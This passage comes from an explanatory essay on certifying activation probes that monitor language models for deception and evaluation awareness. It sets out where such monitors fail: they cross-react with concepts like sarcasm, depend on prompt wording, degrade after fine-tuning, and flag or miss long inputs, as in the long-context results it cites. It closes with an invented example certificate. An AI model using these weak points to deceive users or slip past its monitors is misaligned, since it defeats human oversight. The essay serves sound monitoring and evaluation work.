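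The bound also applies only to texts like the ones the builder sampled. In another of Gao's experiments, 100 independent cases were enough to set a threshold with a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on the false alarm rate. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the rate was 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the new cases came from the same distribution, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

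This kind of calculation works well when the distribution stays the same. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compared ways of setting thresholds for three language models that classified emails, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The usual methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average. Conformal calibration, which sets the threshold by counting how many held-out negatives exceed it, stayed within the target on emails from the same source. The argument for it also applies to probes, because it doesn't depend on where the score comes from.

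### Concepts that nobody has tested

Even if none of the 50 tested concepts triggers the probe, an untested one could trigger it every time. The two-concept model shows why. Let v be the direction of an untested concept. Part of v may be a mixture of the 50 tested directions, and because a linear probe's responses add up, the builder can calculate the probe's response to that part. The rest of v is at right angles to all 50 tested directions. In a model with 4,096 activations, that remainder can lie anywhere in a space of at least 4,046 dimensions, and the panel results don't limit the probe's response to it.

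The builder therefore needs an assumption that connects untested concepts to tested ones. Passing on the concepts most similar to the target doesn't guarantee passing on the rest, because the most similar concepts aren't always the worst cross-reactants. The lie probe fired on computer code, for example, and some antibody drugs bind unrelated proteins.

Another candidate is that every untested concept is roughly a mixture of tested ones. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. They then built a probe for each dataset from the best weighted sum of the other six. These combined probes did worse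 than probes trained on the same dataset without that constraint, so the direction for a new task lay partly outside the span of the known ones. This is only indirect evidence, because all the directions represent correctness rather than different but related concepts. But if six versions of one concept don't span a seventh, it would be surprising if 50 assorted concepts spanned every other concept.

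A more modest assumption is that new concepts come from the same population as the tested ones. Azizian and colleagues also tested this assumption. They trained a probe on six datasets, set its threshold to keep the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts as correct) below 30%, and applied the probe to a seventh.

| How they set the threshold | Average false positive rate | Rate exceeded in a fifth of cases | Average share of correct answers accepted |
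|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal calibration | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Stricter version for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard calibration met the target on average but missed it badly on some datasets. The stricter version did much better but rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. Six datasets are also very few. By the same formula as before, a probe that passed on six randomly drawn tasks could still fail on up to 39% of other tasks.

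With enough random draws, though, this approach gives a usable guarantee. Suppose a builder screens 299 random encyclopaedia topics, with 20 generated texts on each, and finds no topic on which the probe flags more than half of the texts. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the encyclopaedia's topics would produce such a result. This is much weaker than a claim about every related concept, because one topic in a hundred could still be a strong cross-reactant, and users might ask about it constantly. CLSI accepts a similar limit for interference testing.

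### Does the probe measure only its target?

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a questionnaire about depression may partly measure anxiety. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a good measure needs discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't measure things it isn't supposed to. They recommended measuring several traits by several methods. Scores for the same trait from two different methods should agree more closely than scores for two different traits from the same method.

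For a deception probe, the second method could be human ratings of how deceptive each text is. Suppose the probe's scores correlate at 0.5 with these ratings but at 0.7 with the scores of a fiction probe on the same model. The deception probe would fail Campbell and Fiske's test, because its scores correlate more strongly with those of a probe for a different concept than with another measure of deception.

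Comparisons like this don't come with a clear rule for when a difference is large enough. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a formal test based on attempted falsification. A claim earns support, on this view, by surviving a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Coston's starting hypothesis is therefore that the algorithm predicts the wrong thing at least as well as the right thing, and the developer has to show otherwise:

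1. On separate data, convert the algorithm's score into a probability for the intended outcome, and do the same for the forbidden one.
2. For each case, measure how wrong each probability was.
3. Test whether the errors for the forbidden outcome are significantly larger.

If they aren't, the result is inconclusive, so a developer can't pass by testing too few cases. For several forbidden outcomes, Coston uses Holm's correction, a less strict alternative to Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and stops at the first failure. For COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts, two tests checked whether the score predicted rearrest better than it predicted race, and better than it predicted being under 25. The smaller p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025, so COMPAS passed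 neither test.

Coston's main example is a model that predicts law school grades. It passed the test for gender but failed the test for race, as did a version trained to hide race. The result for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data are white. Assigning everyone a 93% probability of being white, without using any information from the score, gives an average error (log loss) of about 0.25. The same method gives 0.69 for an outcome that is true for half of people, such as above-median grades. The model's AUROC, which doesn't depend on these proportions, was also higher for race (0.89) than for grades (0.63 to 0.65), so the concern about the original model is justified. But the version trained to hide race may have failed mainly because of the proportions. A probe builder can avoid this problem by using equal numbers of texts with the target concept only, the related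 concept only, both, and neither.

Even then, the test is lenient. The score T + 0.8N would pass easily despite a cross-reactivity of 80%, because it ranks texts perfectly by the target and gets an AUROC of only 0.75 for the related concept. A builder could keep Coston's logic but test a stricter hypothesis, for example that cross-reactivity is at least 10%. If edited text pairs gave an average cross-reactivity of 4% with a standard error of 2%, the 95% upper bound would be 4 + 1.645 × 2 = 7.3%, and the builder could reject the hypothesis.

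Passing many such tests still wouldn't prove that the probe measures only its target, because each test covers only one named alternative. Coston calls the test "necessary but not sufficient", and Klein also treats clean results as necessary evidence.

The evidence a probe needs also depends on what its builder claims it measures. A probe can detect false statements without reading whatever the model itself uses to decide what is true, but a builder who claims to measure the model's beliefs needs evidence that the probe does read this. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the internal features that a truth probe weights most heavily with those that most affect the model's output. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Disabling features on both lists changed the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that only the probe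 relied on and 1% for random ones. So the probe did read some of what drives the model's answers, but much of its score came from other features.

### Specificity from a few positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim report the most optimistic recent result, in a paper whose title describes activation probes as reliable with a handful of positive examples. They expect misaligned behaviour may be rare, so a company might have only one to ten confirmed cases but thousands of examples of ordinary behaviour. They trained spam probes with 1,750 negatives and honesty probes with 340, and compared them with probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

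The extra negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks for the best kinds of probe. At a 1% false positive rate, the probes caught 9 percentage points more of the spam and 3 points more of the dishonest answers. Doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer examples.

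"Reliable" here means the probes did well on held-out examples from the same dataset, half of them positive. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test related concepts. When they tested the email spam probes on text messages, the benefit of extra negatives mostly disappeared. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught by 3 points. They also note that spam is an easy concept for a modern model.

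Still, their result is encouraging for specificity. The two-concept model predicts that a probe learns to ignore a related concept from negative examples, namely texts that contain that concept but not the target. A builder with only three confirmed lies could still train on thousands of jokes, stories and honest mistakes. The bounds for listed concepts don't require any positives either, so the builder could certify a low false positive rate on all 50 concepts without finding another lie.

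Sensitivity is harder to certify. If a probe detects three out of three new lies, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is only 37%. If it detects ten out of ten, the bound is 74%. The lies must be ones the builder didn't use for training.

### A new probe needs a new certificate

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives strong reasons to doubt that a certificate for one deception probe is evidence about another built by the same recipe. The study examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. Researchers typically build such a probe by taking the difference between the model's average activations on two groups of prompts, one that suggests ordinary use and one that announces a test, which a prompt can do in many ways.

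Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and used every pair with the same tasks. The directions of two probes had a cosine of 0.9995 when the probes used the same pair of prompts but different tasks, and only 0.37 when they used different pairs. More tasks would therefore make the direction more precise but no less dependent on the wording.

The wording could also reverse a scientific conclusion. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, evaluation awareness appeared to increase with size on 21 of the 36 probes and to decrease on the other 15. Two published studies disagree on this question, and both results fall within the range Noël produced by changing the prompts. Consistent differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

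Noël estimates that comparing models fairly would take about nine pairs of prompts if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of pairs would be enough. These estimates come from only four models. The same pattern appeared in two other model families, but the effects varied a lot in size.

Two probes with a cosine of 0.37 can easily have different cross-reactants, even if both have "evaluation awareness" in their names. A certificate should therefore cover only one set of weights. Similarly, a new lot of polyclonal antibodies can contain a different mixture from the last, so laboratories normally run the same patient samples on both lots before switching. A probe builder can make the same check more easily by storing the panel texts and scoring them again with the new probe.

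As a control for one published set of probes, Noël also randomly swapped which prompt in each training pair counted as positive, which made the resulting directions meaningless. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the method reports only the model's best-scoring layer. A certificate should include a control like this, so that users can see how much of a probe's performance comes from the procedure.

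### Changes that void a certificate

A probe's weights can stay the same while the model it monitors changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two models, updated the models, and retested the original probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar were the most stable.

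To repair the damage, Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, usually restoring almost all of the lost AUROC. But AUROC can hide a change in cross-reactivity, and Duan didn't measure how the probes responded to related concepts before and after the repair, so an operator who repairs a probe this way should run the panel again.

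Longer inputs can have an even larger effect. Kramár and colleagues added software code to ordinary coding requests and to requests for help with cyberattacks until each set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three of their probes, all trained only on short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
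|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Adds up the highest scores from 20 detectors | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Uses the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

On short harmless prompts, the three probes look similar. On long ones, the probe that adds up maximum scores flags almost everything, because every extra token is another chance for a high score. The averaging probe's false positive rate improves, but only because the harmless code dilutes all scores, including those of attacks.

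A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) can also invalidate the results, as the role-play instructions did in tests by von Klinski and colleagues.

Changing the threshold has a more predictable effect. Raising it can only reduce false positives, so the old upper bounds on them still hold, but the probe may miss more of its targets. Lowering it can add false positives, so those bounds are no longer guaranteed. A linear probe's cross-reactivity percentages stay the same because they are based on its score, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

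Finally, a panel becomes less reliable when the builder reuses it to improve or choose probes. If a probe fails on sarcasm and the builder retrains it on the panel's sarcastic texts, those texts are no longer a fair test. Even choosing the best of many probes by their panel results makes the chosen probe look better than it is. The builder needs new texts for the final certificate, which is another reason to keep the recipe for generating them.

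### A model certificate

Gao argues that a claim about a monitor is meaningful only if it specifies eight things, including the target, the unit that counts as one alarm, and the data used to set the threshold. The certificate below combines some of these with the contents of a package insert. The probe and all the figures are invented. The panel has ten concepts, so a 1% bound requires 528 clean texts per concept after the Bonferroni correction. The other tests bring the total to about 14,400 texts, not counting the edited pairs for measuring cross-reactivity.

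| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | An attempt to make the user believe something the model believes is false |
| Probe | Weights file D-7; average score over one response; threshold 3.0, fixed before testing |
| Model and use | Model M, version 2.1, system prompt 14; English chat; responses of up to 2,000 tokens |
| Sensitivity | Flagged 157 of 167 new lies told to users; at least 90% with 95% confidence |
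| Ordinary traffic | Flagged 0 of 2,995 randomly chosen responses; at most 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Random topics | Flagged more than half of 20 texts on 0 of 299 encyclopaedia topics; at most 1% of topics with 95% confidence |
| Control | The same recipe with shuffled training labels has an AUROC of 0.52 |
| Exclusions | Sarcasm and acting; misleading but true statements; denials of hidden goals; any concept not on the panel, beyond the random-topic result |
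| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the model, probe, system prompt or length limit, or a lower threshold; earlier if users adopt the model for a new purpose |

The panel results list cross-reactivity first as an average change, then as an average absolute change. The upper bounds hold simultaneously for all ten concepts with 95% confidence.

| Related concept | Cross-reactivity | Texts flagged, out of 528 | Upper bound on false positive rate |
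|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 3% / 8% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Fiction | 12% / 20% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Open refusal | 2% / 6% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Disobedience | 15% / 22% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Surprising truth | 5% / 9% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Honest discussion of deception | 9% / 14% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Computer code | 1% / 4% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Sarcasm | 88% / 90% | 475 | 93% |
| Reciting a lie | 93% / 94% | 500 | 97% |
| Exaggeration (nearest other concept by cosine) | 20% / 26% | 1 | 1.4% |
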